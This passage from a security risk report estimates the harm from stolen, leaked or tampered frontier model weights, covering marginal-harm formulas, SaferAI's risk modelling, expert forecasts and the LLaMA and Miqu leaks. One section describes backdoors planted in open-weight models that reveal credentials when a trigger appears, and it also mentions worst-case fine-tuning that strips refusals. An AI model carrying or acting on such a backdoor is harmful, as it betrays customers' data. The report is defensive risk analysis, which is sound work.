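Suppose a gang would make 2,000 fraud attempts a year anyway, with a 5 percent success rate and an average loss of $10,000. That is $1 million in losses. With a stolen model it would make 10,000 attempts and succeed 6 percent of the time, for $6 million in losses. If the chance that it can run the model is 60 percent:

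M = 0.6 × ($6 million − $1 million) = $3 million a year

Counting all the fraud committed with the stolen model would give $6 million, twice the marginal harm. If there are several holders or kinds of misuse, the reviewer calculates M for each and adds the results.

The stolen model should be compared with the best model that this particular holder could otherwise run. According to Mozilla figures reported by Tom's Hardware, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. A gang with one server is therefore further from the frontier than the headline comparisons suggest. But it probably couldn't run a stolen frontier model either, so r would be low.

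### Four cases

The table applies the steps to four undesirable events involving the same model. The entries are judgments about typical cases.

| Step | A state steals a copy and keeps it secret | A criminal group steals a copy | Someone leaks the weights publicly | An attacker alters the weights in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has a copy | One agency | One group, perhaps its buyers | Anyone | Nobody new |
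| Can they run it? | Almost certainly | Perhaps, on rented or stolen chips | Most people can't, some companies and states can | The developer already does |
| Running copies | Possibly thousands | A few | Many, spread across holders | All of the developer's |
| Safeguards lost | All that the developer runs | The same | The same | Few, but they are meant to catch bad users and may miss a bad model |
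| Likely uses | Spying, cyber operations, its own AI research | Fraud, extortion | Almost anything | Sabotage, stealing customers' data |
| Misuse harm | Probably lowest of the three copying cases | Moderate | Probably highest | Depends on how long it goes unnoticed |
| Strategic loss | Potentially highest | Low, unless the group sells to a state | High | Low, unless armed forces or utilities depend on the model |

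Altered weights need a separate calculation, because the victims are the developer's own customers and the harm lasts until somebody notices:

Harm = customers affected × months undetected × average loss per customer per month

Detecting the change after one month instead of six would prevent five sixths of this loss, but detection is difficult. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes a test in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small open-weight model from Alibaba. The altered model revealed a project's credentials when its input contained a trigger. Another team planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02 percent of a model's parameters. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to check a cryptographic signature before they test how a model behaves, because a behaviour test can't establish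 that the file is the original.

### Why misuse harm and strategic loss rank differently

Strategic loss is the loss of a developer's or a country's lead over its rivals. A state that keeps a stolen copy secret may cause little of the harm that safeguards are meant to prevent, since it has no reason to help fraudsters. It probably also has skilled hackers and capable models already, so the stolen one adds less to its abilities than it would to a gang's. But the state can use the stolen model in its own research, look for weaknesses in systems that rely on it, and plan with a good idea of what its rival's AI can do. The developer and its government, meanwhile, may keep planning as if they still had their lead.

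A public leak probably causes the most harm from misuse, because so many people get the weights, including some with extreme aims. The rival state also gets the model, but so do allied governments and other companies, and the developer soon learns of the loss and can respond. A leak might therefore reduce the country's lead less than a secret theft would. But if the rival state were the only other party with enough chips to run thousands of copies, a leak could reduce the lead about as much as a secret theft and also cause far more misuse.

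It would be better to report the two kinds of loss separately than to add them into one score. To combine them, a reviewer has to decide how many victims of fraud equal a month of a country's lead. Different people may also have to judge each loss. A developer can estimate its lost revenue, but a government can better judge what a rival's gain would mean for national security.

A state's restraint may also be temporary. An agency could keep a stolen model secret for a year and then use it to attack power grids during a war. A reviewer could score such an attack as a separate event with a low probability and a very high consequence.

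### How marginal harm shrinks over time

Once an open-weight model can do what the stolen model does, the thief's copy adds little to misuse. Several 2026 estimates suggest how long that takes:

- Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by four months on average, on an index that combines many tests.
- AISI found a gap of four to seven months in cyber abilities, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.
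- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a slightly longer gap for the leading open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on December 3 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind.

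Suppose a thief takes a frontier model on the day of its release, and the theft initially causes $30 million a month in marginal misuse harm. Assume that this falls in a straight line to zero when open-weight models catch up. If m is the initial monthly harm and T is the lag in months:

Total marginal harm = ½ × m × T

With Epoch AI's four-month lag, the total is ½ × $30 million × 4 = $60 million. If the theft happens k months after release, open-weight models have already closed part of the gap:

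Total marginal harm = ½ × m × (T − k)² ÷ T

| Lag | Theft on release day | Theft two months later |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $45 million | $5 million |
| 4 months | $60 million | $15 million |
| 7 months | $105 million | $54 million |

With a four-month lag, a theft two months after release causes a quarter as much marginal harm as a theft at release, because the monthly harm starts at half the level and lasts half as long. A theft before release causes more. A thief who took the model three months before its release would have about seven months before open-weight models caught up, so the bottom row would apply. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true gap is longer than the gap between public models. At least for misuse harm, a developer has good reason to protect its newest unreleased weights more strongly than last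 year's model.

The straight line is a simplification, since open-weight models improve in jumps as new ones are released. If the marginal harm stayed at $30 million a month until a comparable model appeared, the four-month total would be $120 million.

The harm may also not fall to zero on schedule. Open-weight models can lag further behind in the ability that matters than a general index shows, as the cyber estimates suggest. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that it observed in two closed models in April. CAISI, a US government center that evaluates AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for cyber work at its release in June, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

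Open-weight developers could also become more cautious. Tse and colleagues report that Z.ai gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 first and published the full weights only after safety evaluations. If developers decided never to publish the most dangerous models, a stolen model could retain much of its marginal harm for years.

AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Theft shortens that time, so the first months afterward could be worse than a straight-line estimate would suggest. Damage done in those months remains after an open-weight model catches up.

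Considering only marginal harm can make a growing danger look small. Suppose each of five successive open-weight models raises total misuse harm by 10 percent. Together they raise it by 61 percent (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). Marginal harm is still the right measure for deciding how well to guard one set of weights, because security can only prevent the harm that the theft would add, but a small marginal harm doesn't show that the overall risk is acceptable.

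The decay applies only to misuse of copied weights, not to harm from altered ones.

### Losses that extend to later models

Stolen techniques can be useful for longer than stolen weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, across language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. That is nearly a threefold improvement each year. If the stolen techniques are g months ahead of the thief's own, the thief's computing power becomes more valuable by a factor of:

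F = 2^(g ÷ 8)

Suppose a rival is 16 months behind in its methods and steals all of the leader's. F is then 2², or 4, so a training run that would have needed 40,000 chips now needs 10,000. Without the theft, the rival would have closed the gap through its own research and other people's publications. If it would have caught up with the stolen techniques after 16 months, the advantage shrinks like this:

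| Months after the theft | Months ahead of where the rival would have been | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 12 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 0 | 1.0 |

A rival that trained a new model every four months would build four better or cheaper models before the advantage ran out. By then, the stolen weights of a single model might have been obsolete for a year.

This calculation is rough because the eight-month figure describes the whole field's progress, much of which came from published research, so one developer's secrets account for only part of it. Some techniques also become outdated or reach other labs within weeks, while others remain valuable for years. But the actual total could be larger than the total in the table if the rival uses the stolen techniques to discover new ones and never falls back to its old position.

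These losses belong partly in a review of weights because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. A gang can't train a frontier model, so it would gain little from these innovations, but a state or a rival company could gain a lot. This is another reason strategic loss can be highest when the thief is quiet and well equipped.

### Evidence from open-weight models

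Open-weight models let researchers study what people can do with weights when the developer no longer controls access. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. The simulation had no active defenders, so it was easier to attack than a well-protected company would be. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox had published but not yet shipped.

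OpenAI ran the best-documented worst-case test before releasing its open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could substantially modify the model but could not have trained one like it from scratch. OpenAI made private versions of the larger gpt-oss model that no longer refused requests and were as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. It then compared these versions with its closed model o3 and with existing open-weight models, in effect trying to measure both sides of the marginal harm formula.

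| Area | Result for the modified gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | One point better than o3 on one test and worse on the other three |
| Biology, tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | About the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing |
| Cybersecurity contests | Below o3 |
| Simulated network attacks | No successes without hints, which was also true of o3 |

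The researchers concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability open-weight models already offered, without significantly advancing the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and decided that even the modified model did not reach the High threshold in either area.

Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the modified model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of professional-level cybersecurity contests. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't. The same success rate can therefore lead to very different amounts of harm, depending on how the model is used.

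The study has several weaknesses as a measure of marginal harm. The researchers did not modify the competing open-weight models in the same way, so they underestimated what an adversary could already do. This would make gpt-oss look more harmful by comparison than it was. But a skilled adversary with better data or tools might have made gpt-oss more capable than OpenAI did. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack, so they measured the model's abilities rather than the losses an attack would cause.

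The results are now dated. The closed model that OpenAI compared with gpt-oss in 2025 scored zero on the network attacks, while GLM-5.2 got about a third of the way through AISI's simulated attack in 2026. The simulations differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a reviewer shouldn't use the 2025 results to argue that a stolen model would add little to an attacker's abilities today.

Few developers have published anything similar. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that its authors know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, with reported pre-release tests of this kind. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026), a RAND review published in May, proposes four evaluation standards suited to the particular risks of open weights. Of the 37 model families it checked, all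 released from 2025 through April 2026, only one met all four standards and most met none. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that researchers still don't know how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously.

Open-weight models are also an imperfect proxy for stolen ones. They are usually less capable than the best closed models, so they are a poor guide to what a thief could do with the newest ones. Their release also helps defenders, who can inspect the weights and run them on their own systems. After a leak, a hospital or bank might refuse to use the stolen weights while criminals used them freely, so a leak could do more net harm than an open release of the same model. Because nobody can monitor all the private copies of an open-weight model, researchers know far more about what these models can do than about how much harm people have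 done with them.

A closed developer can avoid the first of these problems by running its own version of OpenAI's test. It has the weights and expertise to create a worst-case version of its newest model, which it can compare with the best open-weight models available that month. This would still produce only test scores, but they would give the reviewer a better basis for estimating s₁ and s₀ than scores from testing the model with its safeguards in place.

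## How can harm from a stolen model be estimated in numbers?

Past incidents provide few of the figures needed to calculate marginal harm, so most have to come from crime statistics, capability tests and expert judgment. The resulting estimates have very wide ranges, but they can show which assumptions matter most.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, made one of the first systematic attempts to quantify harm from AI in two papers published in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks. Although neither paper is about theft, the cyber models assume that attackers can use all of an AI system's dangerous abilities without effective safeguards, which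 is roughly the position of a thief who has the weights and can run them.

### SaferAI's method

The method estimates the harm from one kind of attack with four factors:

Yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per successful attempt

The analysts start by choosing scenarios. In cybersecurity, a scenario combines an attacker (from OC1 to OC5 on RAND's scale), a type of target and a type of attack. Even short lists of each give 560 combinations. SaferAI kept nine, favouring common, realistic attacks in which it expected AI to make a difference.

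They then build a model of each scenario. The chance of success is usually the hardest factor to estimate as a single figure, so the analysts split the attack into the steps an attacker has to complete, such as getting into a network and moving from one computer to another. They take these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' tactics. For each step, they estimate the chance that the attacker succeeds after completing the earlier steps, then multiply these chances to get the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

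The third stage is a baseline, the harm without significant help from AI. SaferAI published its full working for one scenario, in which criminals break into a small or medium-sized business through a flaw in its public web software, copy its data, encrypt its systems and demand a ransom.

| Factor | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
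| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |

The average ransom is low because it includes the roughly 70 percent of victims who pay nothing. The most likely values for the steps of the attack multiply to a 6.4 percent chance of success. With total damage rounded to $0.8 million, the baseline is:

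10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Much of this is guesswork. To estimate the number of groups, SaferAI started with about 700 ransomware affiliates, which are groups that carry out attacks with software from a larger criminal organisation. It assumed that about 200 of them had the right level of skill, that 40 percent of those attacked businesses of this size, and that 40 percent of that subset both stole and encrypted data. About 29 percent of the groups left would get in through a software flaw, which leaves roughly 10 groups. For the number of attempts, three calculations gave 150, 350 and 400 a year. SaferAI chose 200 because it put more weight on the first, which was based on how much work a ten-person gang can do.

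In the fourth stage, analysts link these factors to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI. SaferAI used Cybench, which consists of hacking-competition problems, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that people had reported for a reward. The analysts rank the tasks by difficulty and match each factor to the more relevant benchmark, though the match is sometimes poor. For example, neither benchmark tests ransom negotiation. SaferAI linked that step to Cybench because its cryptography problems might at least indicate how well a gang could encrypt the victim's files.

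Experts then estimate each factor at several levels of AI ability. Analysts might tell them the hardest task an AI can solve and ask how likely a gang with full access to that AI would be to get into a company's network. The analysts can later use a new model's benchmark results to look up the matching estimates without consulting the experts again.

SaferAI collects the estimates with a modified Delphi study. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately and anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own. The anonymity is meant to reduce the pressure to agree with a famous colleague. In SaferAI's version, the experts also discuss their first estimates. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two.

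The last stage combines the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each factor, favoring the values the experts think more likely, and multiplies them to get one possible total for the harm. It repeats this thousands of times, and the totals show how likely each level of harm is if the experts' beliefs are right.

A simulation gives a more realistic range than multiplying all the lowest values and then all the highest. Suppose a reviewer is 90 percent sure that each of four factors is within a factor of two of its central estimate. If all four were at the top of their ranges, the total would be 16 times the central figure. But independent errors partly cancel out. If each factor is as likely to be half its central value as double (a lognormal distribution), then for n factors that are each within a factor of k:

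Combined factor = k^√n = 2^√4 = 4

About 90 percent of the simulated totals would therefore be between a quarter of the central figure and four times it. But errors are often not independent. An expert who overestimates AI in general will probably be too high on several factors at once. SaferAI allows for this by taking all the values in each run of the simulation from the same expert.

### What the cyber models found

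SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for its Delphi study, and nine took part. They worked only on the small-business ransomware risk model, which required 50 estimates from each of them. For all nine risk models, SaferAI also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five security experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked the simulated answers for implausible values.

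In seven of the nine models, the AI of October 2025 increased expected harm above the baseline. Expected harm fell in the other two, which covered ransomware attacks on large companies and spying by the most capable state groups. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers. They also note that the experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the very high values that raise an average. This narrowing is a flaw in the estimates, so the result for state groups is poor evidence that a spy agency would gain nothing from a stolen model.

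The published dollar figures for attacks with AI cover only the small-business ransomware model:

| AI available to the attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of October 2025 | $8.8 million a year | $103 million a year | $1.75 billion a year |
| Able to do every task in both benchmarks | $30 million a year | $196 million a year | $2.9 billion a year |

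The $103 million figure and the $102 million baseline are calculated differently, so their closeness doesn't show that AI made no difference. The baseline is the product of single best guesses, whereas $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution with a long upper tail. SaferAI measures uplift by comparing averages, which are more sensitive to that tail. The range is more informative than the peak, and in the first row the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom.

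Both rows come from the simulated experts. The nine human experts expected AI to increase the harm much more, and the two groups' estimates of the increase could differ by more than a factor of ten. For the steps of the attack, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6 percent of the human ones. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower than the human experts' estimates.

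The human experts also disagreed with each other much more about quantities than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100 percent, while a number of gangs or a dollar loss has no upper limit. But some of the disagreement was about how ransomware works. When estimating the number of gangs, some experts argued that technical skill isn't the main barrier to entry, since LockBit, a large operation, had asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work alone with old ransomware code. When estimating damage, some expected recovery to cost more because attackers with AI would reach more of a victim's systems. Others replied that most small businesses have such weak internal barriers that attackers already reach nearly everything.

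The experts' estimates of damage were among the furthest apart, which is a problem for anyone estimating consequences. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, though they think comparisons between risks can be useful. Their models leave out improvements in defence, which could make the estimates too high.

The AI in the first row is now old. The best model on Cybench had solved 55 percent of the tasks it attempted, and frontier models have improved greatly since. The second row is probably a better starting point for a model stolen in late 2026.

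### Applying the method to a theft

A reviewer has to make two changes before using this method for theft. SaferAI compares a world in which every attacker in a scenario uses AI with one in which none do. After a theft, perhaps only one gang and its customers have the model, so the reviewer should count fewer attackers than after a public leak. The reviewer also has to add open-weight models to the no-AI baseline.

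Suppose a criminal group steals a developer's newest model and sells copies to other gangs, which use them to extort money from mid-sized companies. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Factor | Without AI | With open-weight models | With the stolen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Chance of success | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| Damage per successful attack | $3 million | $3.2 million | $4 million |
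| Harm per year | $12 million | $24 million | $57.6 million |

No single factor doubles between the first column and the last, but the total is 4.8 times as large because the increases multiply. The marginal harm is the difference between the last two columns:

$57.6 million − $24 million = $33.6 million a year

Using the baseline without AI would give $45.6 million, which is $12 million too much.

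The next table varies one factor in the stolen-model column at a time. Each low value is the open-weight figure, as if the stolen model were no better on that factor.

| Factor varied | Low value | Marginal harm | High value | Marginal harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 25 | $24.0 million | 60 | $91.2 million |
| Attempts per gang per year | 6 | $19.2 million | 12 | $62.4 million |
| Chance of success | 5% | $24.0 million | 9% | $62.4 million |
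| Damage per successful attack | $3.2 million | $22.1 million | $12 million | $148.8 million |
| All four together | | $0 | | $753.6 million |

Damage affects the estimate most because its high value is three times its central value, while the other factors' high values are at most double theirs. If the reviewer could research only one factor further, it should be damage. A simulation would give the bottom row a low probability, unless a single mistake affected every factor. That could easily happen if the reviewer had misjudged how capable the model was.

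Some errors affect both sides of the subtraction. If every extortion attack cost twice as much as assumed, harm would be $115.2 million with the stolen model and $48 million with open-weight models, a difference of $67.2 million. Doubling the cost only for the stolen model would give a difference of $91.2 million. A simulation should therefore use the same random value on both sides for anything that doesn't depend on the AI, such as what a day of downtime costs a typical victim.

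The $33.6 million covers one kind of misuse for one year, assuming that open-weight models don't improve in the meantime. A reviewer would add other kinds of misuse but has to avoid counting losses twice. In one of SaferAI's scenarios, for example, criminals steal passwords and sell them. Much of the harm occurs when the buyers use those passwords in ransomware attacks, and a reviewer might already have counted that harm under ransomware.

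### When rare outcomes dominate the average

In the example, the stolen model leads to 14.4 successful attacks a year, with an average loss of $4 million each. Suppose that one successful attack in 1,000 gets out of control, perhaps by shutting down a payment network, and costs $10 billion. The average loss per attack becomes:

0.999 × $4 million + 0.001 × $10 billion ≈ $14 million

Yearly harm rises from $57.6 million to about $202 million. Nearly three quarters of it comes from a kind of attack that happens about once in 70 years. If such attacks were ten times rarer, the yearly total would be about $72 million. The reviewer can't choose between these two totals from recent losses, because a few years of records would probably contain no such attack in either case.

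Estimates from SaferAI's human experts showed a similar pattern. The average simulated harm was above the range containing the middle half of the results because a minority of very high values raised it considerably. Murray and colleagues say their method may not capture the most extreme outcomes well, because experts find it hard to account for such outcomes when giving a best guess and a range. They suggest modelling extreme losses separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a given loss to an average.

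In the example, a reviewer could report ordinary extortion losses of $57.6 million a year and a 1.4 percent yearly chance of an attack costing $10 billion. A manager could then accept the extortion estimate and question the attack estimate, which would be difficult if the report gave only the combined average of $202 million a year. The marginal harm would still depend on how likely the same attack would have been with open-weight models.

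### What 272 experts expected

Other researchers have asked experts directly about the worst outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 AI experts and 24 risks, conducted in three rounds from September to November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

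The panel estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies continued their existing practices. For weapons and cyberattacks, the category closest to the misuse of a stolen model, the average estimate was 21.0 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 15.1 to 27.5 percent. The average estimate for this category fell to 12 percent if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective measures against AI risks.

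The confidence interval of 15 to 27 percent describes uncertainty about the panel's average, not the range in which the true probability is likely to fall. Saeri and colleagues caution that the panellists are specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried. They cite research in which subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. The panellists also disagreed most about the tails, which matter most in estimating catastrophic harm.

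Another problem is a gap in the harm scale. "Severe" financial losses end at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones begin at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss belongs to neither level.

Even if the 21 percent figure were accurate, it would cover misuse of AI by anyone, with any model. If the minimum loss were $100 billion, the expected loss over five years would be at least $21 billion. The theft of one company's model would account for $210 million of that $21 billion if its share were 1 percent, and $2.1 billion if its share were 10 percent. The study gives no basis for choosing between these shares. It is more useful as evidence that many specialists take catastrophic misuse seriously than as a source of figures for a particular review.

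### Forecasts of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute studied a narrower question in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting competitions, to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

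| Situation | Median expert's yearly estimate |
|---|---|
| At the time of the survey | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| The same AI, with protections on the models and on orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 already did when the institute and SecureBio ran the test in 2025. The experts' 1.5 percent figure therefore became an estimate of the present risk without the extra protections.

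The last two rows are useful for scoring a theft. The protections included keeping the models proprietary, making them hard to trick into helping, and requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers. Undoing all of them would raise the yearly risk by 1.1 percentage points. At the study's minimum of 100,000 deaths, that is an expected 1,100 deaths a year, although most years would have none. A leak would raise the risk by less, because it would undo only the protections on the model and suppliers would still screen orders. The increase would be smaller still if open-weight models could already give the same help.

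Past experience is weak evidence for or against these forecasts. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of recent biological attacks sets an upper bound on the baseline risk, but the bound is loose. Even if the risk were a constant 1.5 percent a year, there would be a 47 percent chance of going 50 years without an epidemic of this kind.

They also describe work in which Halstead and Righetti start from a possible experimental result. They ask how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become if AI increased by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza. A developer could measure the change in that share with harmless substitute tasks. Estimating the change in the likelihood of an epidemic would still require expert judgment, but a trial with real people is closer to the harm than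 a benchmark score is.

### Are the numbers worth having?

Critics of quantification can point out that $33.6 million looks like a measurement but is the product of eight guesses. The range can easily get lost when someone copies the figure from a reviewer's spreadsheet into a board presentation. Someone who wants a bigger or smaller security budget can also justify it by making modest changes to several inputs, each of which looks reasonable.

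They can also object that these estimates have no track record, because nobody has compared SaferAI's figures with later losses from attacks that used AI. The Delphi study gives some reasons for doubt. Some of the nine experts gave narrow ranges even when their answers were far from everyone else's, which should usually have made them less certain. One estimated that AI would reduce a factor to a third of its baseline value, apparently because they had ignored the baseline.

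SaferAI ran one check on its baseline reviews. Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them, and the expert objected to all three. The test suggests that a reviewer can catch large mistakes, but it involved only one person and does not show that the other nine probabilities were right.

The method is weakest for attacks that have never happened. If the baseline has no actors and no attempts, the analyst has nothing to multiply and must invent the figures for attacks with AI. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that entirely new kinds of attack would need a different approach. A developer worried mainly about what a rival state might do with a stolen model should expect less help from this method than one worried about extortion.

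The best reply to the critics is that numerical estimates help reviewers find where they disagree. Suppose one reviewer rates the theft's consequence "moderate" and another "very high". They could argue at length without finding out why their ratings differ. If each estimates the four factors, they may find that they agree on the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the chance of success, but that one expects $4 million in damage per attack and the other $12 million. They can then check insurance claims, or may discover that only one of them counted losses to the victims' customers.

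Numerical estimates are also easier to check against later events than verbal ones. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. If losses hardly change from one year to the next, the analysts know they need to review the model. A prediction of "significantly" more damage would be much harder to disprove.

The objection about false precision is partly about presentation, and wide bands would address much of it. Murray and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues that sorts risks into levels spanning orders of magnitude. A reviewer using similar bands could put the loss from a theft between $10 million and $100 million a year and note that the high case exceeds that band. This would show roughly how large the loss would be without implying an exact figure.

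The missing track record is a more serious objection, and for now it is a good reason to trust comparisons more than totals. Suppose the same calculation for the developer's older model gives $1.7 million a year in marginal harm if someone steals it. If the reviewer has underestimated the damage from every extortion attack by a factor of three, the true figures are about $5 million for the older model and $101 million for the newer one. Both estimates were far too low, but stealing the newer model still does nearly 20 times as much harm.

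## What have earlier thefts and leaks cost?

No theft of a leading closed model's weights has been publicly confirmed, so a reviewer has to learn from related incidents. The most useful are two leaks of model weights, a theft of AI trade secrets from Google, and the theft of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The measurable losses to owners were mostly small, but attackers who used the NSA's tools did billions of dollars of damage, nearly all of it to parties other than the NSA.

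### What the owner loses

The simplest way to value an asset is by its replacement cost. RAND cited training costs of up to nearly $200 million for 2023 models. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars in computing power, data and engineering. Bengio and colleagues also put the cost of developing a closed model in the hundreds of millions. A reviewer should check what such a figure includes, because a final training run costs less than the research and failed attempts that lead to it.

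Replacement cost is a good measure of the loss if an attacker deletes the weights and every backup. If the attacker only copies them, the developer has nothing to replace except keys and passwords. Replacement cost can also be far below the loss for other assets. In 2006 a burglar stole a laptop and a hard drive holding the records of about 26.5 million US veterans. Investigators recovered the equipment and found no sign that anyone had opened the files, but the Department of Veterans Affairs still paid $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

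Lost profit is usually a better measure for a copied model. Suppose a model earns its developer $200 million a month and should stay competitive for another six months. If a theft costs the developer 5 percent of that profit:

Lost profit = 0.05 × $200 million × 6 = $60 million

If the thief is a rival company whose copy forces the developer to cut prices, and profit falls by 30 percent, the loss is $360 million. Neither calculation includes the training cost. Six months would also be too short a period if the theft helped the rival build its later models.

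Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method developed by the risk specialist Jack Jones, defines risk by how often losses are likely to occur and how large they are likely to be. It divides losses into six forms, which include both measures. The amounts below are invented and are in millions of dollars.

| Form of loss | What it covers | Someone copies the weights | Someone deletes the weights and all backups |
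|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Work and sales that stop | 10 | 250 |
| Response | Investigators, lawyers, notices to customers | 25 | 15 |
| Replacement | Rebuilding or repairing the asset | 5 | 400 |
| Competitive advantage | Business lost because rivals gain ground | 60 | 200 |
| Fines and judgments | Penalties, settlements and legal costs | 20 | 30 |
| Reputation | Business lost because people trust the company less | 30 | 50 |
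| Total | | 150 | 945 |

A reviewer who uses the list is less likely to forget a cost, but has to avoid counting the same lost customer under both competitive advantage and reputation.

By these figures, the loss from the deletion is more than six times the loss from the copying. That may be correct for the developer. But FAIR measures an organisation's own losses, so the table includes harm to a fraud victim in another country only if it leads to a lawsuit, a fine or a lost sale for the developer. A reviewer who used the total as the consequence rating would put most of the budget into backups.

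### Two leaks of model weights

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies had already spread.

Meta appears to have lost very little from the LLaMA leak. According to its paper, training the largest version took about 1.02 million hours of chip time, which would cost roughly $2 million at an assumed $2 an hour, and Meta still had the model after the leak. It wasn't selling access, so it had no sales to lose.

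The leak may even have helped Meta. Within days, the programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote software that ran the smaller versions of the model on an ordinary laptop, and many others began building on Meta's design. A Google engineer argued in a memo, which became public that May, that Meta was the clear winner because it had gained so much free labour. In July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

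Harm to other people is harder to assess. In June 2023 two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta to warn of the risk of fraud, malware and harassment, but nobody seems to have traced a measurable amount of crime to the leaked copies. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at Chinese military institutions had adapted an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters for intelligence work. By then they could have downloaded a newer model of that size from Meta, so the leak may have made no difference.

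The second case involved the French developer Mistral. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and testers noticed how well it performed. RAND cites a news report that said it performed close to GPT-4. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model. He didn't demand its removal and joked that the user might consider crediting Mistral.

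Both leaks came through people outside the developer who had legitimate access to the weights. The leaks are useful evidence about vulnerability because a reviewer who examined only the developer's network would have missed both routes.

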